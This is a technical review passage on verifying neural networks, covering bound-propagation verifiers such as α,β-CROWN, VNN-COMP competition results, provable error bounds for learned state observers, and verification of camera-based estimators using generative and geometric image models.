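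The lines for a unit depend on the range of its input, so CROWN first has to bound the earlier layers in the same way. Ordinary CROWN picks the slopes of the lower lines by a fixed rule. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound, just as choosing α = 0.5 tightened the bound above. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is sound even if the optimisation stops early.

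Li and colleagues describe the method for computation graphs, which are chains of elementary operations such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs, so the function need not be a plain network. An engineer can therefore include the reference in the function, as with N(x) − x above, and bound the difference directly. Bounding the two separately and then subtracting would ignore that they receive the same input. One of the competition's benchmarks, LinearizeNN, uses the combined approach for an aircraft taxiing controller. It passes the inputs through to the final layer so that a verifier can check whether the controller stays within a margin of a linear model.

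Other tools carry the possible values through the network in richer shapes than intervals. CORA and PyRAT, for example, use zonotopes, which are sets formed by adding several line segments to a centre point. Two quantities that share a segment vary together, so zonotopes keep much of the dependence between quantities that intervals lose.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the input region and bound each part separately. Splitting [−1, 1] at zero is enough for N. On [0, 1] the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so both are exactly linear and N(x) − x = x − 0 − x = 0. On [−1, 0] the units swap roles, and the result is again 0. This proves that the estimator has no error on [−1, 1], so the example loop meets its limit of 0.35.

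The same split would improve interval bounds much less. They are still ±1 on each half, and tightening them to ±0.25 takes eight pieces. In several dimensions this becomes the grid problem again, except that branch and bound doesn't have to split large pieces where the bound is already good enough.

α,β-CROWN is a verifier built on these ideas. It bounds the whole region, discards every part that it can prove safe, splits the remaining parts and repeats. It can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a GPU. The run ends when no undecided part is left, when the verifier finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

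Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. For an image with 3,072 input values, halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers split on hidden units instead, treating a chosen unit as on in one part and off in the other. The parts are then no longer boxes, which makes it harder to bound the output over them. The tool handles this with a multiplier, the β in its name. To find a lower bound on a function F in the part where a unit's input z is at least 0, it subtracts βz from F, for some β ≥ 0. Since F − βz is at most F wherever z ≥ 0, any lower bound on F − βz over the whole box is also a lower bound on F in that part. The tool can then improve β and the slopes by gradient ascent.

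For a ReLU network, the splitting must eventually end, because there are finitely many combinations of unit states and the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. A network with smooth activation functions never becomes exactly linear, however small the parts, so the splitting may go on forever if a claim is true but has no margin.

SuperSimple, a baseline that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition, helps show how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and runs CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 main instances, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. Splitting explains only part of this gap, since α,β-CROWN has other refinements. But on a set of safety properties for control systems, SuperSimple found all six violations and proved none of the six properties that hold.

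### What the tools now manage

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost.

In 2025, eight teams entered (one later withdrew), and the organisers scored 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark counts as regular if at least half of the participants vote for it. α,β-CROWN won and settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95 percent. It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools, and settled 94 percent of a regular track that had grown to 24 benchmarks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92 percent. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming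 assistant.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled every instance in most control-related benchmarks. The table uses figures from Ladner and colleagues, with two image classifiers for comparison. The time limits are averages per instance.

| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
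| LinearizeNN | Taxiing controller against linear models | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| ml4acopf | Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 min | 68 of 69 |
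| ViT | Image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. On the power-grid benchmark, which also contains sines and cosines, the share of instances α,β-CROWN settled rose from 91 percent in 2025 to 99 percent in 2026. It left one instance open there and one in cGAN, but settled all the others in the control-related rows.

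In an adaptive cruise control benchmark from the extended track, the tools gave contradictory verdicts on at least one of the 50 properties. α,β-CROWN reported 34 as proved and 16 as violated, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. The rules accept both verdicts when a counterexample violates the property only within a rounding tolerance, which may have happened here.

These high shares do not mean that verification of learned controllers is solved. Apart from the power-grid networks, the control benchmarks in the table have at most six inputs, while even the small Wheelbot has ten states. Proposers also choose their benchmark's difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team proposed LSNC-ReLU, whose controller they had trained with verification in mind. They replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network to keep other functions out of the problem, so a proof for that benchmark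 applies to the substitute network rather than the original equations.

A manufacturer could run a verifier for weeks and might get better results than these time limits allowed. But the extra time may not help much if the number of undecided parts keeps doubling. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of image classifiers, and 2,994 of them remained undecided.

### What makes a network hard to verify

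The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance, but it settled only 62 percent of the instances for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the benchmark excludes cases where an attack found a counterexample, so the scoring was unlikely to catch a wrong proof. LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters, but in 2025 only α,β-CROWN settled any of its instances, according to Kaulen and colleagues. A year later, PyRAT and NNV found some of its violations but proved none of the 68 properties that hold.

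One reason is the size of the region that a property covers. The VGGNet16 properties allow small changes to a single image, sometimes to just one pixel. Most units then keep the same state throughout the region, so the network is almost linear there. A control property usually has to hold over the whole operating domain, where many more units switch. The cersyve paper points out this contrast. The gap between a ReLU and the line that bounds it from above also grows with the range of the unit's input.

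A network with more inputs can have more linear pieces. Each unit in the first layer switches along a line if there are two inputs, along a plane if there are three, and so on. A single layer of 300 units can divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 45,151 pieces. With five inputs the maximum is about 20 billion, although the three extra inputs add only 900 weights. A good verifier handles most pieces in groups, but it has to separate more of them when its bounds are loose.

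Depth multiplies pieces in a different way. The function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

rises from 0 to 2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. If its output becomes the input of a second copy, the combined function rises and falls twice. Ten copies in a row contain only 20 units but produce 1,024 linear pieces on this interval. A single layer of 20 units with one input produces at most 21.

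Looseness also accumulates with depth. The output of every copy of T lies between 0 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4 after the first copy, −12 to 8 after the second, and −4,092 to 2,048 after the tenth. The calculation for each layer includes values within the previous layer's bounds that the network can't produce, then adds looseness of its own. Linear relaxation slows this growth but doesn't remove it. In transformers, operations such as softmax add nonlinear functions that the verifier has to bound, which is one reason why the small transformers in the table remain difficult to verify.

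The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. For example, N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which a single weight could compute with nothing for a verifier to relax. Li and Nguyen's Relusplitter tool uses this effect to create harder test cases. It rewrites an existing network, without changing the function, so that units that had a fixed state on the region no longer do. α,β-CROWN settled 78 percent of the Relusplitter instances in 2025 and all of a smaller set in 2026.

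Training affects difficulty for similar reasons. In Kaulen's experiment, two image classifiers with the same architecture were trained with a penalty on loose bounds. One was trained and tested for pixel changes of up to 2/255, the other for changes of up to 8/255. The verifier timed out on 14.3 percent of the first network's properties but on only 1.3 percent of the second's, even though the second had to withstand larger changes. Probably the stronger training left fewer units undecided, or some properties became easy to refute. The stronger training also reduced accuracy on unaltered test images, from 85 percent for the first network to 58 percent for the second.

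## Error bounds for learned state estimators

The estimator in the earlier examples received the state x as its input, so its error was N(x) − x. A real estimator receives only sensor readings, which makes an error bound harder to state and prove.

### Why an estimator is harder to specify than a controller

An engineer can check a learned controller by giving a reference controller the same input and comparing the two commands. But the correct output of an estimator is the true state, which is unknown during operation, so a proof of an error bound has to start from a model of the plant and its sensors. The proof has to cover every state and every history of sensor readings that the model allows.

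Different states can also produce identical readings. Suppose a train measures only its speed. Two trains that start 10 metres apart and run at the same speed always produce the same readings, so any estimator gives both the same position and is wrong by at least 5 metres for one of them. A plant is observable if its readings over time distinguish any two different states. Detectability is a weaker condition, under which the readings may fail to distinguish two states provided the difference between them dies away by itself. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) considers plants that are recurrent networks, and proves that a convergent observer of the same form can exist only if a linear version of detectability holds.

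Errors also carry over from one step to the next. An observer predicts the next state from its current estimate, then corrects the prediction with the newest reading. Acharya and Fleck (2026), in *Geometry–Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning-Enabled Observers*, write the error of such an observer as

e(t+1) = (F − αG)·e(t) + d(t)

Here F is the factor by which the prediction amplifies the error, α is the correction gain, and d collects the disturbances. G describes how strongly the correction responds to an error, and depends on the slope of the learned sensor model. A sensor model can have accurate values but an unsuitable slope. With F = 1.2, α = 0.7 and the sensor model h(x) = x, the error halves at each step. The model h(x) = x + 0.01·sin(100x) differs from x by at most 0.01, but its slope varies between 0 and 2. Where the slope is 0, a small error grows by 20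 percent per step.

The growth soon stops in this example because the ripple changes the correction by at most 0.014, which keeps the final error below 0.028. The problem can be worse with several states. If the sensor model does not respond to errors in some direction, no value of α corrects them, and they shrink only if the prediction shrinks them.

### An observer in other coordinates

The Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger observer, or KKL observer, avoids the search for a correction gain. It feeds the measurement y into several simple filters:

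ż = Az + By

The dot denotes a rate of change, and the designer chooses A so that the effect of the filters' starting values fades. Once this effect has faded, the filter values z depend only on the plant's past readings, and hence on its state. If different states always lead to different filter values, the observer can compute the state from z.

A frictionless pendulum making small swings shows how this works. Let x₁ be its position and x₂ its speed, with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, and suppose that a sensor measures only the position. Take two filters, ż₁ = −z₁ + x₁ and ż₂ = −2z₂ + x₁. They settle to

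z₁ = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂,  z₂ = 0.4x₁ − 0.2x₂

Solving for the state gives x₁ = 5z₂ − 2z₁ and x₂ = 5z₂ − 4z₁, so two smoothed versions of the position determine the speed. But the filters carry similar information, so this inverse amplifies errors, with a Lipschitz constant of about 8.3.

For a general plant ẋ = f(x) with measurement y = h(x), the map T from states to filter values must satisfy

T′(x)·f(x) = A·T(x) + B·h(x)

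The left side of the equation is the rate at which T(x) changes as the plant moves, and the right side is the rate that the filters produce. For a plant with two states and one measurement, five filters are enough for almost any suitable choice of A and B, provided that any two different states have different past readings. The equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so Berin-Costain and colleagues train one network, the encoder T̂, to satisfy it approximately, and a second, the decoder, to turn filter values back into states.

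### From the residual to a bound

The encoder's residual is the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation:

R(x) = T̂′(x)·f(x) − A·T̂(x) − B·h(x)

Let e = z − T̂(x) be the difference between the filter values and the encoded true state. Its rate of change is

ė = Az + B·h(x) − T̂′(x)·f(x) = Ae − R(x)

The residual thus acts as a disturbance on a stable linear system. With the diagonal A that the researchers use, if the slowest filter decays at rate λ and the residual never exceeds R̄, then e eventually stays within R̄/λ. A decoder with Lipschitz constant L turns this into a state error of at most L·R̄/λ. The decoder also does not invert the encoder exactly, which adds at most the worst reconstruction error E. In total,

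final estimation error ≤ L·(1/λ)·R̄ + E

Earlier analyses of learned KKL observers used quantities such as the distance between the decoder and the exact inverse of T, which is unknown. R̄, L and E depend only on the known plant equations and the two trained networks, so α,β-CROWN can bound them over a region.

| Quantity | Reverse Duffing | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|
| Worst residual R̄ | 0.000513 | 0.0077 |
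| Filter gain 1/λ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Decoder's Lipschitz constant L | 235.7 | 23 |
| Worst reconstruction error E | 0.0598 | 0.023 |
| Bound on the final error | 0.181 | 0.112 |

The last row follows from the others: 235.7 × 0.000513 + 0.0598 ≈ 0.181, and 23 × 0.5 × 0.0077 + 0.023 ≈ 0.112. The reverse Duffing oscillator has the larger bound, although its residual is 15 times smaller, because its decoder amplifies errors ten times as much. Its equations, ẋ₁ = x₂³ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ with x₁ measured, suggest why. When x₂ is 0.1, the measured position changes at a rate of only 0.001, so small values of x₂ are hard to distinguish and require a very steep decoder, even though the plant is observable in theory.

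Measurement noise enters every filter, and the decoder then amplifies it. Noise of up to 0.033, or 1 percent of the peak output, therefore raises the Van der Pol bound from 0.112 to 0.685. The published formula adds 23 × 0.756 × 0.033 ≈ 0.573 for the five filters. The oscillator's second state stays within about ±2.7, so the certified error is about a quarter of that state's largest value. Part of the increase comes from the proof technique, since bounding each filter's response to the noise separately replaces 0.756 with 0.605 and lowers the bound to about 0.57.

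The bound can also be loose without noise. Suppose the pendulum's encoder uses 0.5x₁ − 0.49x₂ for the first filter, and the decoder is the exact inverse found above. For swings with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the worst residual is 0.014 and the worst reconstruction error is 0.045, so the bound is 8.3 × 0.014 + 0.045 ≈ 0.16. The true final error is zero, because the running observer uses only the filters and the decoder, which are both exact here. The encoder is used only in training and in the proof, so a better encoder can tighten the bound without changing the observer.

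### What the KKL certificate assumes

Both plants have two states and no control input. With a control input, the filter values depend on past commands as well as on the state, so T(x) no longer determines them. *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems* (2026) adds a learned term for the inputs, proves an error bound, and applies the observer to two chemical reactors. But the observer is learned from data without a plant model, so a verifier would have no f to compute the residual with.

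The bound also requires the state to stay in the region where the verifier bounded the residual. The reverse Duffing oscillator conserves the energy x₁²/2 + x₂⁴/4, so from starting values between −3 and 3, x₁ can reach 7.04 and x₂ can reach 3.15. The verified box therefore has to extend beyond the set of starting points. The Van der Pol oscillator has no such conserved energy, but its trajectories converge to a closed loop, and the verified region consists of small boxes around sampled points near that loop. For an ultimate bound, these boxes only need to cover the loop and a strip around it without gaps. Sampling does not ensure this coverage, and Berin-Costain and colleagues report no separate check.

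The proof also defines the decoder's Lipschitz constant L only for values that the encoder can produce, which form a two-dimensional surface in the five-dimensional space of filter values. Filter values usually lie slightly off this surface, where the decoder's output can change much faster than it does along the surface. To close this gap, L must hold in a layer around the surface at least as thick as the bound on e, which is about 0.004 for the noise-free Van der Pol case.

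*Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (Berin-Costain, Liu and Morris, 2026) includes such a layer in its proof and removes both error terms, R̄ and E. The encoder contains layers that leave some coordinates unchanged and use them to compute how far to scale and shift the others. A decoder can recompute the scaling and shift from the unchanged coordinates and undo them exactly, whatever the weights are. The observer also adds the residual, evaluated at its own estimate, to the filter equation. If the estimate is correct, this cancels the residual and the estimate stays correct.

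An incorrect estimate now affects the filters through the correction, so convergence is no longer automatic. The follow-up proves convergence provided that an inequality holds throughout the layer. The researchers tested that inequality only at sampled points, in layers of radius 0.003 for the Van der Pol oscillator and 0.015 for the chaotic Lorenz system, and they state that these tests are not certificates. In simulations of a more strongly nonlinear Van der Pol oscillator without noise, the largest late error was about 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.0019 for an earlier learned observer. With noise of up to 0.001, the two observers' largest errors were 0.0041 and 0.0042. The follow-up thus removes the lasting error included in the first KKL paper's certified limit, but it does not yet certify convergence.

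### Estimators that contract by construction

An estimator contracts if two copies with different starting estimates, given the same measurements, converge to each other at a guaranteed rate. Contraction removes the effect of a bad initial guess, but it does not make the estimate correct. For example, an estimator that always outputs zero contracts, even though its output is wrong whenever the true state is nonzero. For the estimate to approach the true state, the true state must also satisfy the estimator's equations, at least approximately.

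Manchester (2017), in *Contracting Nonlinear Observers*, proposed searching a set of contracting observers for the one with the smallest error on data. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) extends this idea to a flexible class of recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step. A formula for the weights makes the network contracting for any values of the trainable parameters, so ordinary training preserves this property.

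The guarantee on the estimate needs one more number. Start the observer at the true state, give it the correct reading, and compare its next estimate with the next state of the plant model. If the difference never exceeds ρ over the operating domain and the observer contracts by a factor a per step, the error without disturbances eventually satisfies

|x̂ − x| ≤ 2ρ/(1 − a)·√c

The number c describes how unevenly the proof's measure of distance weights different directions, and equals 1 if it weights them equally. With a = 0.95 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.4 if c = 1 and 4 if c = 100. The contraction is proved, but ρ is an assumption about learning error, because training reduces only the average mismatch.

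In the demonstration, the observer estimates the state of a reaction-diffusion process, such as combustion, at 51 points along a line from one measurement in the middle. Its estimate converged in simulation, while a copy of the model run without measurements did not. Since ρ is an open-loop property, a verifier could in principle bound it, but the network and model together have 52 inputs here, far more than most of the control benchmarks described earlier.

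A built-in limit on a network's sensitivity to its input can also reduce its accuracy. In a test on vibration data from an F-16, a network with no such limit had a prediction error of 16 percent. The error was 30 percent for a network whose output was guaranteed to change by at most ten times the change in its input.

Neural contraction metrics start from a conventional observer, which corrects its model's prediction with each reading. A metric is a rule for measuring distance that can weight directions differently at different states. A network learns a metric in advance, and a suitable one yields a correction gain that makes the estimation error shrink. According to *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), the error stays bounded if the learned correction differs from the ideal one by at most ε₀ + ε₁·|x̂ − x|, where x̂ is the estimate and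 x is the true state. In one dimension with contraction rate r, the final error is then at most ε₀/(r − ε₁), so ε₁ must be smaller than r. The theorem assumes values for ε₀ and ε₁, which have to be proved separately.

*Neural Stochastic Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control and Estimation* (2020) extends the method to random disturbances and assumes that the plant is uniformly observable. *Unsupervised Physics-Informed Neural Network-based Nonlinear Observer design for autonomous systems* (2024) assumes fixed limits on the network's error and the noise. *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) describes an observer that contracts everywhere but leaves bounds on its approximation error to future work.

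Neural-Lander, a drone controller that Shi and colleagues published in 2019, estimates an unknown force instead of a state. Near the ground, air from the rotors exerts a force on the drone that simple models don't capture, so a network predicts this force and the controller compensates for it. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weight matrix to limit its largest amplification, and the product of these limits bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The predicted force depends on the rotor command, which in turn depends on the predicted force. A sufficiently small Lipschitz constant ensures that repeated substitution converges to a consistent pair. The stability proof still assumes a limit on the network's prediction error, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant can be wrong by the same large amount everywhere.

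*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the state and an unknown disturbance together. It assumes that the plant is a known linear part plus this disturbance, whose rate of change has a known limit M. Training first adjusts the network's weights so that the estimation error tends to shrink at sampled points, then adjusts them until a large matrix built from the weights has only negative eigenvalues. This condition, a linear matrix inequality, covers all estimation errors without splitting the domain into boxes.

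The paper's basic stability condition cannot hold at very small errors when M is positive, because the disturbance term shrinks more slowly than the terms that should outweigh it. A changing disturbance therefore leaves a lasting error, which the observer can reduce with a scaling factor ε. The plant model contains no measurement noise, but a smaller ε would increase the effect of a real sensor's noise, because the observer multiplies the difference between measured and predicted outputs by 1/ε.

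*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) derives a trade-off between convergence speed and noise sensitivity for general contracting recurrent networks. Let g be a gain that speeds up the network's internal dynamics, and suppose that the measurement and its first ℓ derivatives determine the state. For large enough g, the error from poor initialization decays roughly like e^(−gt), while the bound on the error from noise grows like g^ℓ. The bound grows because the network's internal state contains the ℓth derivative only at a scale of 1/g^ℓ, so the decoder must amplify it and amplifies the noise too. For ℓ = 3, doubling g makes the noise bound about eight times larger.

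The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them. It also measures the decoder's error against the exact inverse, which is unknown, so it does not give a numerical bound for a particular trained network. In one experiment, a standard recurrent network corrected a mobile robot's position estimates after training on part of a dataset covering 27 kilometres of driving. The network had no contraction constraint, but copies with different initial states converged in all 20 trials. This result is encouraging evidence about training, but another sequence of inputs could still keep the copies apart.

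### Verifying a window of measurements

A verifier can treat a recurrent estimator over 50 steps as one feedforward network with 50 copies of the same layers. Some sequences of readings could not come from any real trajectory, so they have no true state to compare the estimate with. To exclude them, the function being verified should also include the plant model, with the initial state, the initial estimate and the noise at each step as inputs. This makes the function deep and gives it many inputs, both of which loosen the bounds. In 2020, Huang and colleagues published an early analysis of estimation over several steps, for a system that tracked a ground vehicle with a neural network and a Kalman filter.

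Contraction can extend an error bound on a finite window to all later times. Suppose a verifier proves a bound that holds 50 steps after the estimator starts from one fixed internal state, for every plant state in the operating domain. At any later time, we can compare the running estimator with a copy that was in this fixed state 50 steps earlier. If the difference between the two is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, only about 0.5 percent of it remains. The running estimator therefore satisfies the same error bound plus a small allowance for the remaining difference, as long as the plant stays in the domain.

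### Learned Kalman filters

The Kalman filter is the standard estimator for linear plants with random noise. It predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction by adding a gain K times the difference between the actual and predicted readings, where K is calculated from the assumed sizes of the disturbances and the sensor noise. KalmanNet keeps both steps but computes K with a recurrent network, which helps when the noise statistics or part of the plant model are unknown. Training the network for a small average error does not by itself ensure that its gains make the estimation error shrink.

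The unstable plant from the earlier examples shows what a guarantee would need. If its deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and v is the sensor noise, the estimator's error follows

e(t+1) = 1.2(1 − K)·e(t) + K·v

With a constant gain and no noise, the error shrinks only if K lies between 1/6 and 11/6. If a limiter keeps the network's choice between 0.3 and 0.9, the error eventually stays within 1.875 times the largest noise value, whatever the network chooses in that range. With several states, K becomes a matrix that changes over time. Checking each possible matrix separately is not enough, because two matrices that each make errors die away when repeated alone can make them grow when they alternate. The proof needs a single measure of distance under which every allowed gain shrinks the error.

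Some learned filters also estimate their own uncertainty. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) reports accuracy close to that of the optimal Kalman filter, even when measurement noise differed between training and testing. But the network's uncertainty estimates did not always match its actual errors, so they cannot serve as error bounds.

Recent theory gives error bounds that shrink with more data. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) studies a two-layer linear network trained to predict the outputs of a linear plant. After a suitable linear transformation, the network's hidden layer approximates the Kalman filter's estimate, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√T for T training samples. For nonlinear plants, *Koopman Kalman Filter (KKF)* (2025) represents the dynamics as linear in a larger space and proves an error bound proportional to 1/√N in probability, where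 N is the number of samples. The constants in that bound depend on the time step, so the bound alone does not limit the error over an indefinite run.

The first of these guarantees bounds the learned estimator's distance from the Kalman estimate, which itself differs from the true state. The standard theory assumes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. Under that assumption, even the exact Kalman filter has no worst-case error bound, only bounds that hold with a stated probability.

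## Estimators that read camera images

The proofs for learned observers started from a formula for the sensor, y = h(x), but there is no such formula for a camera. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead. The image depends on the distance, the look of the car, the weather and everything else in view, and nobody can write down the set of all such images. Similarly, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) note in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that specifying the images a taxiing aircraft might record would require defining every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

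A proof that the estimator's error stays below a limit applies only to a specified set of images. The images that a given state can produce have no exact mathematical description, so any proof uses a substitute set. The proof does not cover images that the camera can record but the substitute set leaves out. If the set includes images that the camera could never record, the estimator may have large errors on them, and then no useful bound can be proved.

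### Small changes to every pixel

The simplest substitute is the set of all images that differ from a recorded image by at most ε in each pixel. Benchmarks for image classifiers use such sets, often with ε = 2/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Suppose asphalt has brightness 0.2 and white paint 0.9. If the aircraft moves just far enough to shift a painted line by one pixel, the pixels along the line's edges change by 0.7, about 90 times that limit. Worn paint changes pixels by as much, and glare can brighten the whole image.

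A larger ε does not solve the problem. With ε = 0.35, every image made of asphalt and paint can turn into the same uniform grey of 0.55. The estimator gives one answer for this grey image, so if the aircraft can be anywhere from 10 metres left to 10 metres right of the centreline, that answer is wrong by at least 10 metres for some position. No estimator could pass, yet the set still doesn't contain the one-pixel shift. The set lets every pixel vary independently, whereas rain, glare and movement change many pixels together. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, likewise object that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and that a pixel-wise limit wide enough to allow for it would be too loose to be meaningful.

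### A generative network in place of the camera

In 2021, Katz and colleagues trained a network to generate images like those from an aircraft's camera. Their test case, usually called TaxiNet, was a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. Software reduces each picture from a camera on the right wing to 8 × 16 grey pixels. An estimator uses these 128 values to compute the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and the controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

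The imitation camera is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator turns an aircraft state and two extra numbers, called latents, into an image. The latents stand for whatever else varies, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. A second network learns to distinguish these images from the simulator's, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network misclassifies. The training set had 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with p up to 11 metres and θ up to 30 degrees either way. Connecting the generator to the estimator gives a function with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for a verifier to handle.

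The team divided the states into a grid of cells, bounded the steering commands possible in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and reaches an area near the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce.

The guarantee therefore depends on how varied the generated images are. The verification tools needed a small ReLU network, so the team trained one to copy the output of a larger generator. Another small network, trained directly against the discriminator, showed signs of mode collapse, meaning that it produced too little variety. A proof using such a generator would be easier, because it would have fewer images to cover, but it would be less relevant to the aircraft.

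To check for this, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. If every real image lies within a distance r of a generated one, and the estimator has Lipschitz constant L, then an error bound for the generated images extends to the real ones with L·r added. But they measured r only at the training images, which all come from one stretch of simulated runway. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, also describe the benchmark as limiting each latent to between −0.8 and 0.8, although training drew it from −1 to 1. This leaves out 36 percent of the latent combinations.

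Cai and colleagues extended the approach to a car that has to brake before an obstacle, using images with up to 24 times as many pixel values. They combined the generator, the networks and several steps of the car's motion into one function, which preserves dependencies that the earlier method lost. On the taxiing problem, the earlier method's final set of possible states was 175 percent larger than theirs.

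Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with what they call a stochastic world model, whose latents are physical quantities that describe lighting and weather, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. They tested the braking system on 10,000 cells of distance and speed. A cell is verified if the car provably stops in time from every start in it, and falsified if at least one start leads to a collision. In the table, similarity compares generated images with simulator frames kept out of training, where 1 means identical.

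| Camera model and verifier | Parameters | Similarity | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The only complete result is for the GAN, the least faithful camera model. It reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure, so the proof covers images that look little like the road. The world model is much closer to the simulator, and nearly all of its unresolved cells are ones the team had not yet analysed.

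The colour result also required replacing the released estimator with a simpler convolutional network. The released estimator uses attention, which verifiers bound poorly, and within 10 GPU-hours the procedure verified only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the convolutional network. The convolutional network is less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the released estimator.

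The proof is stricter than reality in one respect, because it allows lighting and weather to change at every step, 20 times per second. But it does not cover conditions that no latent represents, such as a dirty lens, however wide the ranges are. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their model matches a real camera, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated frames. Other researchers use deterministic world models, which produce a single image for each state and so omit variation in lighting and weather. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), these models add error to the bounds at every step of the loop.

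### Cameras described by geometry

When the scene consists of a few flat shapes of known size, geometry can replace the learned generator. In a pinhole camera, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 533, a point 0.1 metres off the axis appears 44 pixels from the centre at a depth of 1.2 metres and 13 pixels at 4 metres.

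Santa Cruz and Shoukry applied this idea to aircraft landing in 2022 with a tool called NNLander-VeriF. It derives limits on the image directly from a continuous range of camera positions and angles. Estornell and colleagues describe it as rigorous but restricted to one kind of change, a rotation combined with a shift.

A later method produces an error bound for the estimator itself. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, build a camera model that projects the corners of a sign or a runway marking and colours every pixel inside the outline white. Nothing in the model is learned. They use its images to train a network that estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation), then test the network on a grid of poses. Their theorem extends the test to the poses in between:

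worst error ≤ (δ + η)·(L_c·L_e + 1) + E

Here η is the grid spacing and E is the largest error on the grid. Moving a distance η from a grid pose changes the image by at most L_c·η and the estimate by at most L_e·L_c·η, where L_c and L_e are the Lipschitz constants of the camera model and the estimator. The true pose also changes by η, which accounts for the 1. The remaining term, δ, is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. If up to n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L_e·√n.

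For a road sign, the test covered 1.58 million poses at distances up to 1.5 metres, and the published error bounds are 0.43 metres and 21.8 degrees. For runway markings scaled down to 0.3 × 0.1 metres and seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away, the bounds are 2.03 metres and 31.5 degrees. These runway bounds are too loose to be useful, because an estimator that always gave the middle of the permitted region, whatever the image, would never be wrong by more than 1.64 metres and 20 degrees. The median error was much smaller, at 0.13 metres.

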